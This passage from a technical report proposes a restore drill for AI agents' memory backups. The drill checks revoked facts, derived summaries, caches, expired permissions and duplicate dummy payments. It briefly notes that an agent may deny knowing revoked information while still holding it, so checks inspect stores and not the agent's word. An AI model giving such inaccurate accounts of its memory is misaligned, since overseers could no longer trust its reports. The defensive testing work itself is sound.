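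These studies concentrate on resuming tasks. An agent with months of memories and a list of revocations poses a different problem, and the closest test is a small pilot by Ding and colleagues. It tested memory systems on nine sequences of events, including deletion requests, conflicting updates and a permission that had lapsed before a restart. Three systems that stored plain text fulfilled 7 of 15 duties, such as recording a deletion or reporting which permissions were current. A simple program that applied the rules directly fulfilled all 15.

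A system with no memory fulfilled none of the duties, but it also never revealed deleted information. A restore test that checks only for contamination would therefore give a perfect score to an agent that had forgotten everything.

### A restore drill

This report proposes the following drill, which is not an established standard. The drill applies methods from these studies to the week with two backups. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends stating the expected outcome before causing a failure, and running the same work without the failure for comparison. In this drill, the operator does both on a separate copy of the system, with invented data and a dummy payment tool.

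1. Store several harmless facts that the agent should keep, such as the colour of a test office's door, and make the first backup.
2. Have the agent read a test page with a unique marker, such as the claim that the office cat is called Heron-52. Ask it to write a summary that combines the marker with a good fact, and a procedure based on that summary.
3. Give the agent one single-use permission and another that will soon expire, then make the second backup.
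4. Let the agent use the first permission to make a dummy payment, and wait for the second permission to expire.
5. Revoke the marker, repair its descendants and store one more good fact.
6. Destroy the live copy and restore each backup in turn, following the company's normal recovery procedure.

The restore passes only if it meets every condition in this table:

| What to check | Pass condition |
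|---|---|
| Marker record | It is marked as revoked, and no agent can retrieve it through direct, reworded or related questions |
| Descendants | The old summary and procedure are out of use, and the repaired versions don't contain the marker |
| Indexes and caches | Every entry leads to an item in current use, and none contains the marker |
| Permissions | The outside service refuses both the used permission and the expired one |
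| Attempted actions | The dummy tool receives no new payment request for the same invoice, and the earlier payment is on record |
| Good memories | Every good fact is present, including the good part of the summary and the fact stored after the second backup |
| Timing | The agent answers no questions and calls no tools until the software has applied the whole log |

The condition on good memories assumes that the event log contains everything since the backup. If the company accepts losing, say, an hour's memories, it should state that limit before the drill and count the missing memories afterward.

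To check whether the marker is gone, the operator should inspect the store, the indexes and the tool's own records rather than ask the agent. An agent that denies knowing the cat's name may still have the marker in its procedure. *MemSecBench* takes the same approach to memory repair, and accepts neither an agent's statement nor a delete command as proof that a memory is gone.

Like any deletion test, the drill also needs a run that should fail. The operator restores the second backup without applying the log and confirms that the marker, its descendants and the permissions come back.

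One run is enough to check whether a database row has the right status, but an agent's behaviour can vary between runs. Even if the agent makes no second payment in ten independent runs, its true failure rate could be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level. Having the payment service refuse duplicates is therefore safer, and that refusal can be tested directly by sending the same invoice twice.
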